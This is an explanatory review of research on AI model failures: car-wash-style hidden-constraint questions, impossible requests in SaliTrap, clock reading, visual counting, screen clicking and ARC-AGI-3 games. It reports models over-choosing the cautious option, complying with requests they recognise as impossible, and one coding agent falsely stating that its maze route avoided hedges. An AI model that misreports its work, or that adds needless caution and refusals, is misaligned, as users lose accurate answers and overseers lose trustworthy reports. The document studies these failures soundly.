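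The models were right on 84.2% of these attempts on average. Presence questions were by far the hardest, at 61.5%, while the averages for the other four kinds ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%. GPT-5.4 was right 60.6% of the time on presence questions, and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. Part of the difficulty may come from the cue rather than the constraint, because the presence questions used only cues about nearness or efficiency, and nearness was the most misleading cue overall.

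Models also did better when the cue was weaker. Li and colleagues wrote 19 of the situations in three versions, placing the car wash, for example, 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one. One would expect this if the cue and the constraint compete, somewhat as a printed colour word competes with the colour of its ink in the Stroop test.

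### Right answers from a model that always drives

A model can get the car wash question right just because it recommends driving for every errand. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten, but Opper did not ask it whether to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card at the car wash. That errand doesn't require the car, so comparing the model's answers to the two questions would show whether its answer depends on the car having to be there.

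Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, which differ by a word or two. In one of them, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. They then compared two proportions. The first, p<sub>A</sub>, is how often a model picks the cautious option (such as driving) when the constraint is active. The second, p<sub>R</sub>, is how often it picks the same option when they have removed the constraint. The difference is the model's selectivity:

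S = p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>R</sub>

GPT-5.4 picked the cautious option 92% of the time when it was necessary and 31% of the time when it was not, so its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters' selectivity was 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867. A model that always picks the cautious option gets a perfect score on the trick questions, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0.

| | Cautious option when the constraint applies (p<sub>A</sub>) | Cautious option when it does not (p<sub>R</sub>) | Selectivity (S) |
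|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| A model that always picks the cautious option | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

Scores on the trick questions alone overstate a model's accuracy. GPT-5.4 was right on 92% of them but on only 69% of the matching questions without the constraint. Its average over both halves is about 80.5%, some 11 points lower than its score on the trick questions. For a model that always picks the cautious option, the difference would be 50 points. All ten models that Li and colleagues tested did worse when both halves counted, and the ranking changed. Claude Opus 4.6 got every trick question right but came fourth in selectivity.

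Selectivity gives both mistakes equal weight, although one inconveniences the user more. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks there to have their car washed has to go back for the car. A person who only wants safe advice might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to a more selective model that sometimes misses the constraint. But selectivity better measures whether a model takes the constraint into account, and habitually choosing the cautious option won't help when the constraint calls for a different one.

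The paired test also confirmed that presence is a separate problem. Across the ten models, p<sub>A</sub> was 0.73 for presence and at least 0.92 for each of the other kinds. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 47% of its attempts at presence questions and nearly all of its attempts at the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on presence. Only 16 of the 100 pairs tested presence, so the figures for single models are rough.

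Researchers who use a language model to grade answers can introduce the same bias. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of answers and told it which constraint the situation was about. When the question had that constraint removed, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no such mistakes when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

Li and colleagues claim only to describe how models behave. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model. It describes the failure as one of routing, in which the model represents the constraint but that information does not reach the part of the computation that determines the answer. The paper explains missed constraints this way, and attributes the opposite mistake to a general bias towards the cautious option.

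### Noticing the problem and carrying on

A model may also mention the constraint and then ignore it. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the man might need to drive his car into an automatic wash, but still chose walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies this behaviour with SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as described. One user wants to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. Another plans to study the day after tomorrow to raise their mark on an exam they took the day before yesterday. The requests contain many prices, distances and times that could lead a model to start calculating.

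A model avoids the trap if it points out the problem and does not plan or calculate as if the request made sense. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models avoided fewer than 30%. Models did worse on requests with more numbers.

These percentages do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected the items for causing failures. They tested each request on four strong models and kept it only if it caused a failure. If a model avoided the trap too easily, they had the request rewritten to hide the trap better. All four models were also among the 12 in the final test. Wu and colleagues did not test people on the items, so there is no human baseline. Some items are dense enough that a hurried reader might well start calculating too.

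Several models often noticed the trap and complied anyway. GLM-5.1 did so on 44.0% of the items and avoided the trap on 27.1%, so it complied in about three in five of the cases where it noticed. Wu and colleagues' higher figure of 86.2% leaves out cases where the model recognised the trap and refused straight away. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same calculation gives about one in five. An answer that complies but mentions the problem is less harmful than one with no objection, since a user who reads it closely will see the warning, though a program that extracts only the number of trips will miss it.

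Wu and colleagues then took the cases where four of the models had noticed the trap but still complied, and asked those models about the impossible premise alone, without the sand, the prices or the schedule. The models judged it correctly in 90.1% to 96.5% of these cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary common sense, but that the task suppresses it.

The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment supports it less than the percentages suggest. The models had already mentioned the problem in their original answers, so it is unsurprising that they could recognise it again. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the harder cases, in which a model calculated the number of trips without objecting. The new question also removed most of the task, which is finding the one fact that matters in a long request. It isolated that fact and asked whether it was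 realistic.

### Prompts that seem to fix it

The most successful prompt for the car wash question makes the model state the goal before it answers. Jo borrowed STAR, a formula from job interview training in which the speaker sets out the situation, task, action and result. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 17 correct answers out of 20. In all 17, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it wrote about getting the person there. This fits the way models produce text, since a stated goal becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

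In a second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same ten-line prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 attempts. Jo then placed the STAR instructions inside the prompt of a real interview coaching product whose instructions had grown to more than 60 lines. Accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, in 20 attempts each.

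Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion first. In one separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk.", then worked through the STAR steps, realised that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. Most failures were different, and with the profile that scored 0%, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be there. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words. Any of these instructions could have caused the drop, and Jo did not test them separately.

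Hay, at IBM, says that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off, as it was in Jo's second study. Opper's results only partly fit this explanation. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but two other reasoning models did worse: Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right.

Jo's studies used only the version of the question in which driving is right, so they can't show whether the prompt made the model more attentive or just more inclined to drive. Li and colleagues tested three general prompts on both questions in each of their 100 pairs. The first asked the model to think step by step, the second to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources, which is close to what STAR does. They tried each prompt on four models, and only one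 of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.04.

The measured effect of the prompt that asks for a list of conditions depends on the test. On the 500-prompt test, it raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the pairs, it lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.04, because the model more often chose the cautious option unnecessarily. The two tests differ in wording, format and grading, and Li and colleagues can't tell which difference is responsible.

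A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent place or object in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 did about as well as before on the trick questions, but it picked the cautious option 31 percentage points more often on the other questions. Its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

These findings are consistent with Jo's result. The pairs cover five kinds of constraint, and three of the four models already got most of the trick questions right, so they had little room to improve. A prompt could still help a lot with presence questions, but anyone recommending one should also check that the model still tells people to walk when they can.

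Wu and colleagues' test of their proposed remedy has the same gap. When they told models to check first whether the tools and conditions in a request could work, GLM-5.1's rate of avoiding traps rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every request in SaliTrap contains a trap, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. We don't know how many sensible requests the instruction would make these models refuse.

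A simpler approach is for users to state the constraint themselves. When Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher than when they added an irrelevant clause of the same length. The benefit was small for models that already rarely missed the constraint. But users have to think of the constraint before they can state it, and by then they may not need the advice.

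### Newer models

Models released since the original post often, but not always, get the question right. The later Opper poll is undated, but it includes GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Of the 49 models that answered, 36 chose walking. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 chose driving. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash chose walking, although the last two had each been right ten times out of ten in February. Each model answered only once, so the poll is weak evidence about any single model.

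GPT-5.5 gave conflicting advice in two other Opper polls. In one it recommended driving because the car would otherwise stay behind, and in the other it recommended walking over to check availability or pay. The polls may also have run the models with different settings from those Li and colleagues used. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro made almost no mistakes on the presence questions in the paired test in July 2026, yet all three recommended walking in the poll of 49.

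Claude Fable 5, the model behind the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Grok 4.5 both chose driving in a further Opper poll. There appear to be no published tests of models released in autumn 2026 on either the original question or the paired ones. Even a perfect score on the original would now be hard to interpret. Danilevsky says the viral version no longer works because models have learned it, and Claude Fable 5's answer in the poll called the question "a classic trick question". A new pair of questions about a less famous errand, one with the constraint and one without, would provide much better evidence.

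## Reading a clock face and other simple visual tasks

The car wash question reaches a model as text, but a picture has to be converted first. Software cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and a separate neural network, the image encoder, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The language model receives these vectors along with the tokens of the question. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, for example, a picture of 1,024 by 768 pixels becomes 64 × 48 = 3,072 vectors. Many models merge neighbouring patches to save computation, and companies rarely publish the details for their commercial models.

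A vector may record that a dark, slanting line runs through its patch, but the model still has to infer that the line continues in the next patch and that the whole line is a clock's minute hand. The encoder runs only once per picture, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could still return to the picture by using different vectors as it writes out its reasoning. Someone can bypass the encoder for a grid puzzle by typing it out with one character per cell, but nobody can do that with a photograph of a clock.

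### What reading a clock requires

To read an analogue clock, a person finds the hands, tells the hour hand from the minute hand, judges the angle of each and combines the two. At h hours and m minutes, the angles in degrees, clockwise from the 12, are:

minute hand = 6m

hour hand = 30h + m/2

The hour hand therefore also indicates the minutes, which helps when the hands look alike. At 10:31, the minute hand is at 186° and the hour hand at 315.5°. A specialised clock-reading network described in *It's About Time* (2021) swapped two hands of similar length and read this time as 6:51. At 6:51, the hour hand would be at 205.5°, most of the way from the 6 to the 7, but the hand the network took for the hour hand was only just past the 6. People notice the mismatch and try the hands the other way round.

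*Lost in Time* (2025) found that leading models could not reliably interpret the positions of clock hands or answer questions about dates on a calendar, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars*. *Lost in Time* lists spatial skills, planning, working memory and sustained attention among the abilities these tasks involve.

### ClockBench

The best-known test of clock reading is ClockBench, which Alek Safar published in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Safar drew 180 clocks from scratch so that models could not have seen them in training. The clocks use 36 faces, some with Roman numerals, mirrored layouts or colourful backgrounds.

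ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* includes four questions about each clock, 720 in total. The first is whether the clock shows a valid time and, if so, what it is, including the seconds and the date if the dial has them. The others require the model to add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle, or convert the time to another time zone.

In one test, five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, and the best of 11 models read 13.3%. People may have missed about one clock in ten because the test also asked them to spot impossible times, which is harder than ordinary clock reading. The models' accuracy was 3.2% on clocks with Roman numerals.

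The models' wrong answers were also much further off than people's. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, gives a median error of three minutes for people and one hour for the best model. Misreading the hour hand by one numeral produces an error of an hour. The Decoder reports median errors of up to three hours for other models. Random guessing on a 12-hour dial would also give a median error of three hours, measured the shorter way round.

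Scores have risen quickly since then. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reports figures from Stanford's AI Index 2026, where GPT-5.4 High led with 50.6% and people scored 90.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 came last, although it missed none of the hidden constraints in the paired car wash test. According to Illingworth, by mid-September 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol Max had scored 66.7%, five times the best score of a year earlier, and the human baseline was 90.7%. Nobody seems to have published ClockBench scores for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable.

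Models that reasoned more did not score higher on an older, undated version of the leaderboard. The version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B that answers directly led with 39.4%, while the version trained to reason first scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, and GPT-5 High, which reasons at length, scored 11.1%. These versions also differ in training, so the reasoning itself may not have lowered the scores, but it clearly did not help with reading clocks as it did with counting letters.

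### Lines, overlaps and counts

Reading a clock requires knowing a convention that children take years to learn, so a model could fail at it and still see the image perfectly well. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) avoids this complication by using plain drawings of lines and shapes. In one task, described in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), the model has to say whether two lines cross once, twice or not at all. In others, it has to name the letter inside a red circle or follow a coloured path on a subway-style map.

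In another task, models had to count five to nine overlapping circles arranged like the Olympic logo. The researchers made 240 pictures, varying the picture size, circle size and line thickness, and another 240 with pentagons instead of circles. Models could already count circles that did not touch, but the researchers hypothesized that a model with "blurry" vision would lose track of the circles where they overlap.

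Newer tests are more demanding. In *BabyVision* (2026), people solved 95.0% of the mazes, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.0% and GPT-5.2 solved 15.0%. The gap was smaller on questions about how an object looks from another side, where people scored 93.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.7%.

Zhang and colleagues, whose picture puzzles include the grassland counts, also examined how models fail. Three of their tasks require the model to follow a line and list what it passes. In 18 runs by five models at various levels of reasoning effort, no model listed an entire route correctly. Most went wrong within the first step or two, sooner than a model would if it slowly lost its place.

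The models usually undercounted, and they missed a larger share of the items as the true number rose. Models also tend to undercount letters, even though they receive letters as text rather than as images. When asked which parts of two panels differed, GPT-5.5 answered "none" almost every time at medium effort or above, and so missed every real difference. A test that used only identical panels would not reveal this failure.

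More recent results for GPT-6 Astra are better but very uneven. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions about pictures, all of which three people had answered correctly. Each model had three attempts at each question, and one right answer was enough to count it as solved. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% overall, more than any other model. It solved 84.0% of the line-tracing questions but only 27.5% of the counting questions, and no model did better at counting. In a picture with 106 rings of a particular colour, GPT-6 Astra counted 56, 78 and 121 in its three attempts.

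As with SaliTrap, the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models answered too easily. People could also zoom in on the images, while some of the models received resized versions. Counting the best of three attempts, however, favors the models, since most users ask only once.

### Why models misread pictures

One explanation is that the encoding loses detail. A thin line takes up little of its patch, and the vector for that patch may not record exactly where the line runs. This probably causes some errors, but models can often locate very small things. In *PointerBench*, Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked models where to click in screenshots of 1,024 by 768 pixels. The spreadsheet targets included dividers one to three pixels wide. Claude Opus 5 hit 98.8% of all spreadsheet targets and Claude Fable 5 hit 97.6%, although Fable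 5 hit only 78.1% of the handles for resizing rows. A spreadsheet is regular, so a model might infer where a divider must be, but it could hardly come within a few pixels if the encoding had lost most of the detail.

A more direct test varied the length of a pointer. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports 1,110 trials in which models had to identify which label a pointer indicated. Claude Opus was right in all 185 of its trials when the tip reached the labels, but only about half the time when the tip stopped short. The pointer and labels were visible in both cases, but the model could not reliably extend the line across the gap. This fits the one-hour errors on ClockBench, because the hour hand is short and usually ends well inside the ring of numerals. The subtitle of the 2024 study, *Failing to translate detailed visual features into words*, also attributes the problem to a step after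 the encoder.

Models may also have seen too few clocks that show unusual times. Fu, González and colleagues (2025) consider this the probable cause in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*. Watches in advertisements usually show ten past ten, so a model trained on pictures from the internet sees many examples of that time and few of the other 719. Image generators, which learn from similar pictures, show the same bias. When a prompt did not mention a time, 67% of the images in *It's Always 10:10* (2026) showed 10:10. Asking for another time only reduced this bias, while giving the generator a reference image removed it.

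Some models tend to give the expected answer, whatever time the clock shows. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 72.88% of the photographs of real clocks and 50.74% of the computer-generated ones, although few of the clocks showed that time. GPT-5 gave this answer for more than 20% of the photographs. A lack of practice alone would produce more varied errors. As with common and rare ciphers, the frequency of an answer in training seems to influence a task in which it should not matter.

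Su and colleagues found the same tendency with words. They showed models a picture in which a speech bubble contained the misspelling "cirto" and asked for the text. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts. That word suits the bubble, which was shaped like an explosion, and a person reading a comic might make the same correction without noticing. The three people who checked the question did not, presumably because they knew they were supposed to copy the letters.

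Expectation can't explain everything, because current models do use the picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, gave GPT-6 Astra 522 tasks with and without the images. The model scored 53.6% with them and 6.6% without, and it solved only four tasks in all three attempts without the images. Many of the lucky answers were to questions with two options, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. Zhang and colleagues got a different result on their 85 puzzles, where GPT-5.5 without reasoning text solved two whether or not it received the picture. So a model can make good use of one picture and almost none of another, and it may fall back on a likely answer mainly when it can't get the correct one from the picture.

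Another of Su and colleagues' pictures hid a panda in zigzag stripes, and all four models named other animals, mostly cats and tigers. This resembles a known weakness of image classifiers, networks that only assign a label to a picture. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that a team led by Biyu J. He of New York University tested more than 200 such networks for a September 2026 study in iScience. People beat all of them when an object could be identified only by its overall shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports a similar experiment in which each object had the texture of another. Five networks identified the object by its shape in 35% of trials on average, compared with 87% for people, although only the people had instructions to go by shape. Neither study is direct evidence about language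 models, which are trained differently and can reason about what they see.

### What helps, and how far it carries over

Training on more clocks helps up to a point. The specialised network of 2021 learned largely from computer-generated clocks and could then read real ones in various styles, even in blurry pictures. Fu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could do the same for GPT-4.1. They report progress, but the models had limited ability to generalise to different clocks. *It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) still found that models struggled with clocks in real-world scenes.

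Illingworth suggests that scores on ClockBench rose because anyone can generate as many labelled clocks as they like once there is a score to improve. If so, the gain may be smaller on pressure gauges and compasses, which also require following a pointer to a scale. Testing the same models on a new kind of dial would settle the question, but no such test of GPT-5.6 appears to exist.

Another remedy is to split the task and leave the arithmetic to a program. *It's Always 10:10* used AI readers to report where the two hands pointed, and ignored the time they gave. A fixed rule then decided whether the hands showed the requested time, allowing five minutes of error for the minute hand. The readers agreed with one another on 96–97% of the dials. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, since two readers can make the same mistake. A program also can't correct a hand position that the model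 misread.

The three coding agents that took Zhang and colleagues' puzzles wrote programs to analyse the images. They solved between 43% and 66% of the puzzles that involved comparing shapes and patterns, where a program can cut out a template and measure it. They did worse on the 25 puzzles about following a path, solving 1, 3 and 10 of them, and none of the agents could count tangled loops. Each puzzle took the agents 12 to 15 minutes and cost between $2.74 and $7.63, while people needed about half a minute.

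Many of the failures came from programs that worked badly on realistic textures. In one maze of hedges, a program mistook a shadowed hedge for an open corridor and drew a route through it. The agent looked at the drawing and wrote that the route never crossed a hedge. A person would have seen the mistake at a glance, but the agent had used the program because its own vision was weak, and it had to rely on that same vision to check the result.

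There is less evidence that cropping helps. Enlarging part of a picture gives small details more patches, which should help if lost detail is the problem. The agents inspected images about as often as they ran code, but their crops sometimes caused errors. In one case, a badly scaled crop distorted the outlines the agent was comparing. Zhang and colleagues did not test cropping separately from code, so their scores can't show how much cropping contributed.

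### Misreading a screen

When a model operates a computer, misreading the screen can lead it to take a wrong action. The harness takes a screenshot, the model replies with coordinates to click, and the harness clicks there and takes another screenshot. A click in the wrong place can open the wrong menu or change the wrong cell, and the model then plans its next step from a state it did not intend.

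PointerBench, by Sacco and colleagues at the software company Warmwind, measures single clicks separately from planning. Its 1,500 tasks cover spreadsheets, text documents and 100 professional applications. Claude Fable 5 did best with an average of 83.2%, but it scored only 69.6% on text. It found the right word 90.2% of the time and the right character 70.4% of the time. It drew a tight box around a passage or field in 56.0% of attempts. In the professional applications, icons made up 38.0% of the tasks but 57.3% of all the models' failures. To click the right icon, a model has to know what the symbol does as well as where it is. The main results include no human score, so they don't show how easy these targets are for people.

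Some very low scores had little to do with vision. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 3.1%, mostly because it gave positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 although the instructions specified pixels. After Sacco and colleagues converted its answers, the score rose to 78.1%, so the model could evidently find most of the targets. The conversion would be easy to build into a harness, but without it the agent would click in the wrong place nearly every time.

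OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as state of the art on computer use, but that ranking doesn't show how often it misplaces a click. Large mistakes tend to be visible because the next screenshot shows an unexpected window, but small ones are harder to catch. In PointerBench, no leading model placed the text cursor correctly more than half the time when the target was directly before, after or between words. If the cursor is one letter off, the next screenshot looks almost right, but the agent's text will go into the middle of a word.

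## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games. A model receives each screen as text, so it has no image to misread, but nobody tells it what the game is about or what the controls do. In March 2026 the leading models all scored below 1%. In September one of them scored 99.9%, partly because models had improved and partly because the testers let it use different software.

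### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, makes the games. Its co-founder François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. In these puzzles, the test-taker saw a few pairs of grids, worked out the rule that turned the first grid in each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, explains how the games go beyond these puzzles.

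Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and can bump into each other. The games have four-character codes such as ka59, because a real name might hint at how the game works.

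The instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and otherwise explain only how to reply. The player has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level is easy and introduces the basic move, which later levels combine with new rules.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, which have 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026). It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its annual competition. Scores on the public and semi-private games are not comparable. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as deliberately easier than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder.

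### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, and it depends on how many levels a model finishes and how many actions it needs. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a finished level is

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here h is the human baseline, the number of actions a typical person needed, and a is the number the model needed. If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 0.25. An unfinished level scores 0. Reasoning does not count as an action, so a model can reason at any length before each move without lowering its score.

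The score for a game is an average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a model finishes three of six levels. It matches the baseline on level 1 and takes twice as many actions as the baseline on levels 2 and 3. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 2.25 / 21 ≈ 10.7%

A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, which is 6/21 or 28.6% here. The total is the average over all games, so a model can make some progress and still get a very low total. For example, in a game with seven levels, a model that plays level 1 perfectly and then gets stuck earns 1/28, or 3.6%.

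### How well people do

ARC Prize often states that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two untrained people out of a panel of around ten finished each game on their first attempt, not that most people did.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results of 342 attempts at the public games. Players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who played the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did. Only six of the 25 games were finished by more than half of their players. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

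These figures may understate what people can do. Testers had about 20 minutes per game in a 90-minute session and earned $5 for each game they finished. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, which means many testers gave up early, perhaps to try an easier game.

The opening levels of a game are usually easy for people, though the whole game often isn't. In the five public games that had exactly ten players each, 43 of the 50 players finished at least one level.

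The human baseline for a level is the median among the people who finished that level. ARC Prize first used the second-best player, but found that one lucky choice could affect the scores too much. The baseline is demanding on late levels because it counts only the people who got that far. Matching it on the last level of bp35 means doing as well as one of the two people, out of 14, who reached the end.

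### What went wrong in spring 2026

When ARC Prize released the games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models it tested, with 0.50% on the semi-private set. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. To find out why, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of these two models on the public games. The staff wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the normal test, so they ran it again in a mode that prompted it to describe what it was doing, which means its explanations and its score come from different runs.

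Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and then dip it to reproduce a painted pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by step 4 and the key that applied paint by step 6, but it never combined the two actions and did not finish any levels. At least 10 of the 11 people who played cd82 finished two levels.

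Models also mistook the games for games from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea.

The third kind of failure was to finish a level without understanding why, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59. Opus 4.7 recognised that level 1 has two characters and two outlined targets, but it wrongly inferred that a click teleports the active character. GPT-5.5 correctly reported that the player can switch to the second character, so this is probably what a click does. Level 1 could be finished despite the mistake, and Opus 4.7 did so in 37 actions. Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push objects, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on each target to "fill" it and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game.

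Half of the ten people who tested ka59 got no further than Opus 4.7. Three finished no level and two finished only the first. The gap between people and the model is much clearer in ar25, a game about mirrored movement, where nine of ten people finished at least five levels. Opus 4.7 understood the mirroring by step 4 and finished level 1, but in level 2 it took until step 227 to discover that the player can move the mirror's axis. It then invented rules about punching holes and got no further.

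According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 settled on wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect, but it kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

### What the harness deleted

OpenAI later found that the harness had been deleting much of what its models worked out, which may explain why they seemed unable to learn from experience in these replays. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems the company found when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score.

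The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. On the next turn, the model could see its earlier moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again.

The harness also removed the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 frames. If the same limit applied in spring, the harness had removed the start of ar25 long before Opus 4.7 discovered the movable axis at step 227.

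OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. One kept the model's reasoning text from turn to turn, and the other condensed old context instead of deleting it (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, which cut its gap to the average tester from about 35 percentage points to 10. It wrote only about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to start over each turn. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed level 1 with the official harness.

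OpenAI had an interest in a higher score and ran the test itself, though anyone can replay the public games. It changed both settings at once for its headline figure, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Forgetting does not explain every failure in the replays. Opus 4.7 formed its wrong theory of ka59 within 37 actions, when the game record should still have fitted in the window. In cd82, the two discoveries it failed to connect were only two steps apart. Models were also told that the harness would carry their entire reply forward, so they could have written their theories in their replies. OpenAI's models may have tended not to do this, because OpenAI trains them in a setup that keeps their reasoning text.

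### Which settings are fair

ARC Prize had deliberately kept the harness simple. In the technical report, the foundation argues that a specialised harness mostly measures the intelligence of the people who built it. A builder who has seen the games can put the right strategy into the instructions or choose exactly the tools the games require. An AI system with general intelligence should cope without such help, as the human testers did. Using the same harness for every company's models also makes their scores easier to compare.

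To support this, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but stayed at 0.0% on bp35. The foundation concludes that improvements on games the builders have seen do not carry over to others, but the Duke harness's improvement did carry over to tr87, which was not one of the three games. That harness let the model search its own history with code, which could help in many games.

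The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet changed which test settings he accepted after OpenAI published its results. He still ruled out any harness designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it, but he accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that companies would then be tested under different settings, and considered this acceptable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

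Chollet's line seems better, because retained reasoning contains no information about the games except what the model has worked out itself. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so deleting the model's reasoning made the two tests less alike. The objection about comparing companies is fair, and the simplest way to address it is to publish both scores, which ARC Prize now does.

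### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with the "provider adapter", which retains reasoning and uses compaction.

ARC Prize ran each configuration once, but it tested six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, all six runs scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the result does not depend on one lucky run. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and Astra did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). ARC Prize does not explain this difference. One possible reason is that, without private reasoning, a model does more of its thinking in its visible reply, where the harness can preserve it.

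With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is more impressive because the baseline on hard levels comes only from people who finished them. Once a model has learned a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to still distinguish people from AI, because a model might solve a game but need far more exploration.

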